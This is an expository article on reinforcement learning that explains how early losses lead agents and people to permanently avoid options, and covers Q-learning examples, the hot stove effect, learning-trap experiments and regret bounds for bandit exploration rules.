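# Early Losses, Safe Exploration and Permanent Avoidance in Reinforcement Learning

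## Early losses and the two kinds of caution

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from rewards and punishments. The agent may be a program, a robot or, in models of behaviour, an animal or a person. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to try different actions, and some will turn out badly. An early loss is a punishment or low reward that arrives before the agent has learned what an action is worth. Such a loss can matter far more than its size suggests, because the agent may avoid that action permanently, even when trying it again would bring more reward. Machine learning researchers mostly treat this as a problem of collecting data. Researchers who study anxiety and chronic pain see what looks like much the same pattern in people who keep avoiding a place or a movement. The causes of the avoidance can differ greatly, though, and a remedy for one may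 do nothing for another.

### The agent and its estimates

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a *state* (roughly, where it is), takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward*, and moves to a new state. Punishments are negative rewards. The reward and new state depend only on the current state and action, and possibly on chance. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state.

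The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected *return*. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, define the return from time $t$ as a discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

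Since the agent does not know the returns in advance, it keeps estimates. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, revises the estimate after every step:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \eta\, \delta_t$$

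The prediction error $\delta_t$ is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, minus the value the agent had expected. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of this error is added to the estimate. The update changes only the estimate for the action that the agent took, so every other estimate stays the same, even if it is wrong.

The agent still needs a rule for choosing actions from its estimates. A *greedy learner* always picks the action with the highest current estimate. Softmax choice gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls the randomness and lower temperatures bring the agent closer to greedy choice. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* gives the example of an agent at a temperature of 1, which picks an action valued two units below another about 14% as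 often as the better one.

Reinforcement learning agents face a conflict between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it takes the action that currently looks best, and explores when it chooses an action at least partly for what it may learn. Exploring loses reward whenever the action turns out to be worse, but an agent that never explores learns only about the actions it already prefers.

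### Left or Right

Suppose an agent is at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode. Going right gives a reward of $-0.5$, then a reward of 1 one step later. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, going right is worth $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.4$, which is more than 0.1. In general, going right is worth $\gamma - 0.5$, so it is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.6.

The figures are simplified from a maze in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper used the maze to simulate a learner with a separate fear system, and the term "safety-efficiency trade-off" comes from that model. The maze was T-shaped. A reward of 0.1 lay to the left, and a reward of 1 lay to the right, behind a patch of painful states with a total penalty of at least 0.5. The original maze has more steps, and discounting over them left the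 right-hand goal only marginally better. The two-step version makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

Suppose two agents both go left. The first does so knowing all the figures, including the loss of 0.5 and the gain of 1 behind it. It gives up the later gain to avoid the loss. Since it already knows the maze, its behaviour would change only if it weighed outcomes differently or turned values into actions differently, and more data about the maze would have no effect.

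The other agent has no information about the later reward of 1, so it treats Right as a loss of 0.5 with no later reward. This is an exploration problem, which information can solve. It might be enough for the agent to reach the end of the corridor once, be given a map, or see another agent return with the reward.

From the outside the two look identical, so the practical test is to supply the missing information and see whether the choice changes.

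An agent can collect the 1 without learning what Right is worth. Suppose a Q-learning agent has a learning rate of 0.5 and estimates that all start at zero, and it goes right once. At the fork it receives $-0.5$, and because the next state still has a value of zero, its estimate for Right drops to $-0.25$. One step later it receives the 1, but that raises only the estimate for the corridor, to 0.5. The trip's return was 0.4, yet the estimate for Right is still negative, so a greedy agent will go left from then on. Further trips would bring the estimate to $-0.15$, then 0.0125, then 0.15. Right would therefore overtake Left on the fourth visit, but a greedy agent stops going right after the first.

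This agent lacks computation as much as experience. Mahajan and Seymour describe hybrid methods, such as Dyna, in which the agent builds a model of its environment and trains its values on simulated experience. An agent that replayed its single trip often enough would raise its estimate for Right to 0.4 without entering the corridor again.

### What exploring is worth

If an agent doesn't know what comes after the loss, trying Right means accepting a certain loss for an uncertain reward. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to a reward of 1 at the end, and otherwise expects nothing there. If it will face the fork only once, Right is worth $-0.5 + 0.9p$, which beats Left only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. So even an agent that thinks the reward is more likely than not may do better to go Left.

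If it will face the fork $N$ times, the sum changes. One visit settles the question, and the agent can then take whichever side is better on the remaining $N-1$ trips. Ignoring discounting between trips, the visit pays for itself when

$$p > \frac{2}{N+2}$$

The break-even probability is one in ten with 18 trips ahead and one in a hundred with 198. An agent that expects many more trips should therefore give up the 0.5 even when the chance of success is quite small. This doesn't apply to an agent that already knows the figures, because it has nothing to learn from a visit. For that agent, Right is worth 0.4 a trip however many trips remain.

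The calculation also assumes that the agent will be able to make the second trip. Mahajan and Seymour begin by noting that some mistakes, such as those that cause severe injury or death, prevent any further learning. If a bad outcome at Right could end the series, the later trips no longer make up for the first one in the same way.

### Avoiding a loss with the figures in view

People avoid known losses even when this means missing larger gains, at least in the laboratory. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a planning task with six states and two buttons. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* recounts that the volunteers learned where each button led before the experimenters attached gains and losses to the moves, with symbols on the screen as reminders. On each trial, a volunteer planned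 two to eight moves and received every gain and loss along the way. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, and the largest gain was always 140.

The volunteers tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, which Huys and colleagues call pruning. Pruning cost the group with losses of 140 no money, because they could always avoid the loss by an equally good route. It cost the other two groups money, especially the group with losses of 70. The fitted tendency to prune did not differ between the groups. In all three, most volunteers (14 of 15, 12 of 16 and 14 of 15) were more likely to stop evaluating after a large loss than elsewhere.

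The volunteers may simply have hated losses, or they may have been unable to look far ahead. Huys and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing statistical models of the choices. The volunteers did weigh the largest punishment about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest reward, but models that allowed for this still fitted better with pruning than without it. A general reluctance to plan deeply also did not account for the extra reluctance after a large loss. A later study, *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, again found that participants cut off branches that began with a large loss, whatever the branch was worth. It found no difference in pruning between the depressed and healthy groups, although the 2012 study had linked stronger pruning to mild depressive symptoms.

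The volunteers differ slightly from the fully informed agent at the fork. In small problems they accepted a large loss to reach a larger gain, but they avoided the same sequence when it came deeper in a longer problem. They had the figures but seem not to have added them up. Still, more facts about the task would not have helped them, so by that test their caution counts as avoidance of known losses.

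### Regret, and two senses of recovery

To say what avoidance costs, one needs a measure. The standard one is *regret*: the total reward lost by comparison with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines regret after $T$ rounds as

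$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

where $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$ and $\mu^*$ is that of the best arm. In problems with many states, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same idea: the expected gap between the reward that the agent collects and what the best policy in hindsight would have collected.

Each trip to the fork is one round, worth 0.4 for Right and 0.1 for Left, so each trip to the left adds 0.3 to regret. An agent that always goes left has regret $0.3T$ after $T$ rounds, which grows in proportion to time. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than that, so that the average loss per round falls to zero. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) states the condition as $\lim_{T\to\infty} R_T/T = 0$ and calls an algorithm that meets it "no-regret". Such an algorithm can still have regret, because no round can contribute less than zero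 to the total. Later rounds therefore never cancel an early loss, but its contribution to the average shrinks as $T$ grows.

Much of the literature on exploration relies on the idea that, in Mahajan and colleagues' words, "early losses can be overcome by later gains" when reward and punishment share a single currency. The phrase conflates two kinds of recovery. *Behavioural recovery* means that the agent returns to an option it had come to avoid and learns its true value. *Payoff recovery* means that later gains make up for early losses, in the sense that average regret falls to zero. At the fork the two occur together, because there is only one good option and the agent must return to it to do well. Elsewhere, one can occur without the other.

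An agent can recover its payoff after early losses without returning to the options that produced them. With few options, though, greedy choice is risky. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that the best arm may disappoint on its first pull, after which the greedy learner never pulls it again. The bias towards low estimates that comes from sampling disappointing options less is called the hot stove effect. In an example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), greedy choice misses the best arm with a probability of at least 1%, which is enough to make expected regret linear because the loss in those cases grows in proportion to time. The paper also proves near-optimal regret bounds for greedy choice in problems with very many arms, provided that the learner starts from a suitable random subset. The learner still abandons good arms after bad luck and doesn't return to them,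 but it loses little because it soon finds another arm that is nearly as good.

An agent can also recover in its behaviour but not in its payoff. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent picks an action at random with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the one that looks best. At the fork it will eventually return to Right, however badly the first visit went, and in time learn that Right is worth 0.4. But it keeps exploring after that. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the left branch on 5% of trips even when it has nothing left to learn there, and loses an average of 0.015 per trip, or 15 over a thousand trips. This rate never falls. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) computes the same kind of loss for a bandit with $K$ arms in which the best arm leads the others by one half: each round of fixed-rate exploration adds an expected $\varepsilon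 (K-1)/2K$ to regret. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the solution is to reduce the exploration rate as the number of rounds grows.

### Five causes of lasting avoidance

*Permanent avoidance* means never again choosing an option or entering a state, whether or not avoiding it is right. It can come about in five ways:

1. The agent stops collecting data about the option, so a low estimate that began as bad luck never meets the evidence that would correct it.
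2. The environment offers no way back, because the loss itself has cut the agent off from the reward it could have had.
3. A safety rule keeps the agent out of any state or policy that its data do not yet certify as safe.
4. The agent's objective weighs bad outcomes so heavily that the option ranks low even when every estimate is accurate.
5. The agent keeps a separate memory of punishment, which later rewards cannot overwrite.

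An agent with missing data is like the ignorant agent at the fork, and an agent with a loss-averse objective is like the informed one. The other three fit these two cases less neatly. A safety rule may keep an agent from making the observations that would satisfy the rule. A memory of punishment can push an agent away from a loss it fully understands, and can also keep it from finding out what lies beyond. In the maze simulations of Mahajan and colleagues, a stronger constant fear bias meant that less of the larger reward's value spread back along the path to it, so caution about a known pain left the agent knowing less about a gain.

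Mahajan and Seymour similarly divide the engineering methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. They apply the same distinction to patients, asking whether someone who avoids too much is pursuing a distorted objective or applying a poor rule of thumb to an ordinary one. Observing the avoidance alone will usually not show which.

### When staying away is right

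An agent is usually right to give up an option. Slivkins describes an algorithm for two arms that relies on permanent avoidance. It alternates between the arms and keeps a confidence interval around each average, of half-width $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$ after $n$ pulls. Once the top of one interval falls below the bottom of the other, it abandons the arm with the lower interval and never tries it again. The chance that any interval misses the true value is at most $2/T^2$. If none does, the abandoned arm is the worse one, so no behavioural recovery is needed. Expected regret after $t$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{t \log T}$, which is sublinear.

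So avoidance is a mistake only if two conditions hold. First, the option must be better than what the agent does instead, judged by the agent's own objective. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values Right at zero and is correct to go left, even if someone else would consider it too impatient. Second, the agent must still be able to reach the option, with enough time left for the gain to outweigh the loss from returning.

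The agent's shortfall also depends on the benchmark. If a rule forbids any loss above 0.3, the agent can never enter the corridor. It then does 0.3 worse per trip than the best policy overall, but no worse than the best policy that obeys the rule, so the shortfall comes from the rule rather than the agent.

Mistaken avoidance can also be reasonable. If an agent has one trip left and a 50% chance of finding a reward behind the loss, it should go left, even though half the time it will miss the better option.

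## How avoiding an option preserves a mistaken low estimate

The loss on the right side of the fork was the same on every trip, but the rewards from most options vary from one try to the next. A few unlucky tries can therefore make a good option look bad, and the low estimate is then a reason not to try it again.

An agent that overrates an option keeps choosing it, and the disappointing payoffs bring the estimate down. Experience therefore corrects overestimates but tends not to correct underestimates, so estimates end up too low on balance even when good and bad luck are equally common. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too.

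Denrell and March wanted to explain why people and organisations so often seem averse to risk and change. A learner that repeated whatever had worked would behave in much the same way, even without the cautious character or culture usually given as the explanation. It would neglect risky options, and also new ones that look worse at first than they are. Denrell's 2005 paper *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* applies the idea to acquaintances. People seek out those they like, so a bad first impression is more stable than a good one.

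In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell shows that a learner who cares only about average payoff may come to prefer a fixed payoff to an uncertain option with the same average and a symmetric spread of payoffs. This can happen even under an optimal learning policy. The preference can reverse if the uncertain option usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally much less, since many learners will then have seen mostly the good payoffs.

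### Two rounds of sampling

Early models of the effect assumed that a bad experience might make a learner stop sampling an option altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if the learner only samples the option less often. For instance, an employer who prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when the first choices turn the job down.

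In the model, a learner tries an option $k$ times and averages the payoffs to get $\bar{x}_1$. If $\bar{x}_1$ is above a threshold $c$, the learner tries the option $h$ more times, and otherwise only $l$ more times. The final estimate $\bar{x}_2$ is the average of all the payoffs from both rounds. Payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

In Denrell's example, a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff is positive or once more if it is negative. Later payoffs have an expected value of zero. If the first two payoffs average $+1$, the learner tries the option ten more times, and the expected final estimate is $2/12$, or one sixth. If they average $-1$, the learner tries it only once more, and the expected final estimate is $-2/3$. The two starts are equally likely, but the negative one has four times as much effect on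 the expected final estimate.

With $\sigma = 1$, the mean distance of the first average from zero is 0.56. Learners whose first average is positive end with a mean estimate of about 0.09, a sixth of that distance, and learners whose first average is negative end with about $-0.38$, two thirds of it. The mean of the two is $-0.141$, although the option's true value is 0.

Most learners also end up with an estimate below zero (58.7% according to Denrell, 58.5% by an exact calculation). About 37% of those who start above zero later fall below it, because ten new payoffs can easily outweigh two old ones, while only about 20% of those who start below zero climb back above it.

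Denrell's general formula for the expected estimate can be written as

$$E[\bar{x}_2] = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \left(\frac{1}{k+l} - \frac{1}{k+h}\right) \sigma\sqrt{k}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{k c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor $\sigma\sqrt{k}$ is the standard deviation of the first-round total, so it measures how far luck typically moves that total from its mean. The difference in brackets is how much more weight the total gets after a small second sample than after a large one. In the example it is $1/3 - 1/12$, or a quarter. The constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4, comes from averaging over the normal distribution. The exponential is 1 when the threshold equals the true mean. It shrinks as the threshold moves away in either direction, because most learners then take a second sample of the same size.

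The sign depends on whether $h$ is larger than $l$. A learner who investigates bad news more thoroughly than good news has $h < l$ and ends up too optimistic.

More variable payoffs increase the bias. With $\sigma = 5$, the expected estimate is $-0.705$, five times as far from the true value. The first averages lie further from zero on both sides, and the second round corrects most of the high ones but leaves most of the low ones unchanged. The share of learners with estimates below zero stays the same because multiplying every payoff by five changes no signs.

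Variability matters even more when the threshold is away from the mean. Suppose the learner cuts back only if the first average is below $-1$. With $\sigma = 1$, about 8% of learners cut back and the bias is $-0.05$, while with $\sigma = 5$, 39% cut back and the bias is $-0.68$.

### Why better averaging does not remove the bias

None of this depends on the normal distribution or on a single threshold. Let payoffs have any distribution with mean $u$, and let the second sample size $n(\bar{x}_1)$ be at least 1 and increase strictly with the first average. Denrell proves that the expected final average is then below $u$. If the sample size decreases with the first average, the expected final average is above $u$. The proof comes down to one line:

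$$E[\bar{x}_2] = u + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1,\ \frac{1}{k+n(\bar{x}_1)}\right)$$

A higher first average leads to a larger sample and therefore a smaller fraction, so the covariance is negative. (The printed proof omits the factor $k$, which does not affect the sign.) If the payoffs are also symmetric around a single peak, more than half of learners end up below $u$.

The result also holds for learners who give recent payoffs more weight. They move their estimate a fixed fraction $b$ of the way towards each new payoff, as a Q-learning agent does when there is no next state. With $b = 0.5$, half of the error from the first round remains after one further payoff, and less than a thousandth remains after ten.

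A Bayesian learner allows for small samples by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over what options of this kind are worth, and changing its belief less when it has little data. Denrell shows that the mean belief of such learners equals the prior mean, whatever rule determines the second sample, so they have no bias on average. A rational belief already includes everything the learner can anticipate, so the expected change from any further sample is zero.

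Even so, most learners end up with beliefs below the prior mean, provided that payoffs and prior are both normal and better first beliefs lead to larger samples. With a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and the same sample sizes as before, 53.4% hold a negative belief when payoffs also have a standard deviation of 1, although only half of the options are below zero. Denrell reports 57.7% for noisier payoffs. (The text gives their variance as 5, but the model produces that figure when the standard deviation is 5.) The average belief is still zero because learners with negative beliefs have seen just three payoffs and stay fairly close to zero, while those with positive beliefs have seen twelve and can move further from it.

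Denrell describes this majority as underestimating the option, and their estimates are below the prior mean. But each learner's estimate is as likely to be above its own option's actual value as below it, because its remaining uncertainty is symmetric around its belief. The learner would therefore need to observe more payoffs to improve its estimate, since correcting for pessimism would not help.

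### When the bias fades

If the learner keeps sampling, the average payoff converges to the true mean, so the bias disappears in the long run. A larger first round also reduces the bias. With ten initial tries instead of two, the expected estimate in the example is $-0.05$, and with fifty it is closer to zero than $-0.01$.

If an unlucky learner takes no second sample, rather than a smaller one, the formula gives $-0.235$ instead of $-0.141$. More importantly, the learner never sees another payoff that could correct its low estimate. An agent that keeps sampling a disappointing option, even rarely, can still correct its estimate, though slowly.

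Avoidance is less likely to preserve a mistaken low estimate when past success has less influence on the next choice. Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable recall all lead learners to choose risky and new options more often. They also found that these changes make learners more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

Other people can also cause someone to keep sampling an option despite a low estimate of it. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* predicts that bad first impressions will change more often when someone keeps meeting the person anyway. An employee who has to work with a disliked colleague gets further samples of that colleague's behavior, which someone free to choose would have avoided.

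### First outcomes in human choice

Psychologists have looked for the effect by asking people to choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein, 2013) analysed more than 200,000 such choices from an earlier experiment, in which 200 students at the Technion in Israel each worked through 12 problems of 100 choices. One button always paid the same amount, and the other paid a high or a low amount at random, averaging roughly the same as the first. Participants saw only the payoff of the button they pressed.

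Because chance determined whether the first press of the risky button paid well, comparing high and low first payoffs within each problem gives a fairly clean measure of their effect on later choices. Participants chose the risky button on 31% of later trials after a low first payoff and on 47% after a high one. The difference was still statistically significant on the hundredth trial.

Reduced sampling explains surprisingly little of this pattern, even though the pattern looks like the hot stove effect. Shteingart and colleagues fitted an ordinary Q-learning model to each participant and simulated the same problems. The simulated learners also sampled bad-looking options less, yet they chose the risky button 40% of the time regardless of how they had started. From the thirteenth trial, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. Such a learner has trouble reproducing the human pattern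 at any learning rate. If the rate is high, the first payoff changes the estimate a lot, but later payoffs erase that change. If the rate is low, the change lasts but is small to begin with.

A second model, in which the first payoff from each button completely replaces the starting estimate and ordinary learning begins only after that, fitted much better. It gave 32% and 47%, almost exactly the human figures. People seem to give the first outcome special weight, and after a bad one they press the button less often, which slows the correction of their estimate. They did not avoid the button permanently, since even after a bad start they pressed it on about three trials in ten. Avoiding it reduced their payoffs only slightly because the two buttons were worth about the same.

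People also tend to judge options from small samples, which can have the opposite effect. A small sample often contains no rare event, so people act as if the event were less likely than it is. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) used a problem that sets the two tendencies against each other. One button paid 4 points with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing, averaging 3.2 points, while the other always paid 3. People who overlook the rare zero will prefer the risky button, and those put off by getting a zero will prefer the safe one.

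In earlier experiments by Barron and Erev, participants chose the better, risky button 63% of the time, which suggested that reliance on small samples influenced them more than the hot stove effect did. Fujikawa's 42 students in Kyoto chose it 48% of the time over 400 trials. In another problem, the risky button paid 32 points with a probability of 0.1 and the safe button always paid 3, so both tendencies favoured the safe button. The students chose the risky button 22% of the time, compared with 28% in the earlier experiments. Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect matters about as much as reliance on small samples.

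The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two sets of participants came from different experiments and ordinary dislike of risk would also make people favour the safe button. The individual results from the first problem are more informative. Two students never pressed the better button in 400 trials, three pressed it once and one pressed it twice. Some of these students may have had a bad early payoff from the button and never corrected their low estimate of it, but the two who never pressed it can't have been reacting to one.

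Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* describes work by Dittmar and Duchin in which company managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the theory, but the managers' preferences may also have changed after the shock, or they may have learned something true about risk.

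### Learning traps

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, noted that the simple version of the effect, with one uncertain option, had been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They produced a related effect in a task where payoffs had no randomness.

Suppose a bee is dangerous only if it is both spotted and six-legged. Someone who is stung by a few such bees may decide that spots signal danger and stop looking at legs. They then avoid every spotted bee, including the two-legged ones, which are harmless and would have given them honey. Since they learn nothing about bees they avoid, they never discover the mistake. In Denrell's model, the bias vanishes when payoffs don't vary. Here it can arise without any real randomness, because the payoffs from spotted bees seem to vary at random to anyone who ignores legs.

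Rich and Gureckis first simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories, which shifts its attention towards features that have been useful. When the model received feedback only on the bees it approached, it went on avoiding some good ones. This bias disappeared when they switched off attention learning, or when they gave the model feedback on the same number of trials, picked at random regardless of its choices. The model therefore had enough data, and the bias arose because its own choices determined which data it got.

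Next, 101 people did the task online. Each saw 64 bees, earning 2 cents for harvesting from a friendly one and losing 10 cents for harvesting from a dangerous one. Half were told whether each bee they avoided was dangerous, while the others learned only from their own harvests. In a later test without feedback, the group with full information chose correctly on 81.5% of trials, compared with 71.5% for the other group. The group with less information also followed a one-feature rule more closely and estimated that 35.8% of bees were dangerous, when the true figure was 25%. The difference between the two groups' estimates was only marginally significant.

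In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use "learning trap" to mean a stable false belief that persists despite extensive experience. In their later experiments, people still fell into the trap when the experimenters changed the task in ways meant to prevent it. The page *The limits of learning* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two successful repeats. In one, the effect on one-feature responding was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

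The order of early experience affects how often people fall into the trap. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) varied the first 24 bees in a similar task, with about 75 people in each condition. Two groups saw the same numbers of each kind of bee in different orders. One group met the dangerous bees before it had seen every kind of safe bee, so a single feature seemed to explain the losses. The other saw all the safe kinds first. Among people who got feedback only on bees they approached, 42.7% of the first group ended up using a one-feature rule, compared with 28.9% of the second and 21.3% of those who saw the bees in random order. A large loss before people had seen every safe kind clearly made the trap more common, but showing all the safe kinds first gave no visible protection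 compared with random order.

More frequent losses can also make this learning trap less common. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, repeated the task with 215 people and reversed the payoffs for some. In the reversed version, people lost a point for approaching most bees and earned 3 points only for approaching those with both critical features. Among people who got feedback only on the bees they approached, the reversal raised the odds of learning the full rule by the final test about eightfold. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention.

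The hot stove effect may be a simpler explanation. A one-feature rule makes people avoid too many bees under the original payoffs, and they never see the error. When the payoffs are reversed, the same kind of rule makes them approach too many, and they get stung until they correct the rule.

People who explore more should correct mistaken low estimates more often. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better.

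### Feedback on the options not chosen

If missing data cause the avoidance, people who can see what the avoided option would have paid should stop avoiding it. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that such feedback will increase risk taking, which is consistent with experiments. The feedback also removes most of the learning trap. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 21% to 43% of people used a one-feature rule when they learned only from the bees they approached. With full feedback, 4% to 8% did, even when a large loss came early.

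Full feedback does not always solve the problem. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which one option gradually became better or worse. With feedback only on their own choices, participants picked the better option in the later part of the task 44% of the time if the changing option improved and 67% if it declined. The hot stove effect would produce this gap, because people who have given up on an option can't see it improving. But with full feedback, the figures were 52% and 64%. About half of the gap remained, so missing data explain at most part of participants' slowness to return to an option that had improved.

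Watching someone else do better seems to help less than full feedback. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let trapped learners observe a partner who chose perfectly. Some escaped, but most did not. The main difficulty was working out the partner's rule from the choices. For example, a learner who sees the partner approach a spotted bee still has to work out that the partner chose it because of its legs.

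## Exploration rules that return to an option after bad luck

A learner that sees only its own rewards can correct a mistakenly low estimate of an option only by trying that option again. An exploration rule determines when it does. Researchers usually compare such rules on the multi-armed bandit. Each of its $K$ arms has a fixed reward distribution that the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls. Pulling an arm doesn't affect the later rewards of any arm, so the learner can always go back to one it has stopped pulling.

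Suppose arm $i$ pays $\Delta_i$ less on average than the best arm, and let $T_i(n)$ be the number of times the agent pulls it in $n$ rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write expected regret as

$$R(n) = \sum_i \Delta_i\, E[T_i(n)]$$

Regret therefore depends only on how often the agent pulls each worse arm. The agent has to pull these arms often enough to learn that they are worse, and rarely after that.

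### How a greedy learner loses the best arm

A two-armed bandit gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The better arm wins with probability $m$ and the other with probability $m-d$. A greedy agent pulls each arm once and from then on pulls whichever arm has the higher average reward so far. When the averages are equal, it pulls a fixed favourite, which it picked by a coin toss before the first pull.

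With probability $1-m$, the better arm loses its first pull and has an average of 0. The other arm's average can't be below 0, so the better arm can at most tie. If the coin toss favoured the other arm, the agent never pulls the better arm again, and it loses $d$ on average in each of the $n-1$ rounds after the first. The loss and the coin toss are independent, so

$$R(n) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)\,d\,(n-1)$$

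Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, proved this bound for a learner that seems to explore more than a greedy one. In every round, it draws a random sample, with replacement, from each arm's past rewards and pulls the arm with the highest sample average. The randomness doesn't help after a first loss, because a sample drawn from a single zero is always zero. The same argument applies to greedy choice.

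With win rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is about 20 over a thousand rounds and 20,000 over a million. The true figure is higher because the agent also gets stuck, whatever the coin toss, if the better arm loses its first pull and the other arm wins, since the other arm's average then stays above zero. Counting those runs raises the chance of immediate abandonment from 20% to 30%. The 1% chance in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* is the probability that the better arm loses its first pull and the worse arm wins its first pull when their win rates are 0.9 and 0.1 (0.1 × 0.1).

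A longer trial period makes abandonment rarer but doesn't rule it out. If the agent begins with $k$ pulls of each arm, Kveton and colleagues' bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^k d\,(n-k)$. With five pulls each and the same win rates, the bound is only about 0.5 over a thousand rounds, though it still grows linearly with $n$. It also covers only the runs in which the better arm loses all five pulls. An arm with a win rate of 0.6 wins two or fewer of its five pulls about 32% of the time. Its average is then at most 0.4, and the other arm's average, which settles near 0.5, may never drop that low.

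An agent can get stuck on a worse arm even if the best arm has had no bad luck. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes three arms with win rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and an agent whose estimates all start at 0.5. If the agent starts with the worst arm and wins twice, it will most likely stay there, because its estimate for that arm settles near 0.7, above the 0.5 it still assigns to the arms it hasn't tried.

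### When greedy choice works anyway

Greedy choice does well when many arms are nearly as good as the best, because the agent then has to be unlucky with all of them. If $N$ of the $K$ arms are within $\varepsilon$ of the best, *Be Greedy* bounds the regret after $T$ rounds by

$$T e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_k \Delta_k$$

The first term accounts for bad luck with every near-best arm. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is $0.61T$ for 100 such arms and $0.007T$ for 1,000. The second term accounts for settling on an arm slightly below the best, and the other two account for trying the poor arms.

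A short horizon also favors greedy choice, since a rule that explores thoroughly may still be exploring when the rounds run out. For a smooth problem with a continuous range of actions, the paper compares greedy choice with MOSS, an algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate. Greedy choice has the better guarantee up to about 12,000 rounds.

Varied circumstances can also make a greedy agent explore. Suppose a clinic sees each patient's age and test results before choosing between two drugs. A drug that looks worse for most patients may still look better for some, so a greedy clinic keeps prescribing it to those patients and collecting data on it. *Be Greedy* summarises earlier work proving that greedy choice is asymptotically optimal for two arms when rewards depend linearly on such features and the features vary enough. The paper sets this case aside on the grounds that many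 practical problems lack that much variety.

### Random tries and optimistic starting values

An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps returning to every arm, but its regret grows in proportion to time. The rate should therefore fall, though not too fast. If an agent with two arms picks at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, it makes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$ random pulls of each arm in $n$ rounds. That is fewer than four in the first thousand rounds, but the number grows without limit, so the agent keeps returning to both arms. If the probability is $1/t^2$ instead, the expected number of random pulls of each arm is at most 0.82 however long the agent runs, so it may never return to an arm it has abandoned. The best rate depends on the gap between the arms' mean rewards, which the agent doesn't know.

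Random exploration also wastes tries on arms that the agent has already ruled out. In another example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with 600 wins on the first and 400 on the second, and a third arm five times, with two wins. Random exploration tries the second and third arms equally often, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best and the third might be.

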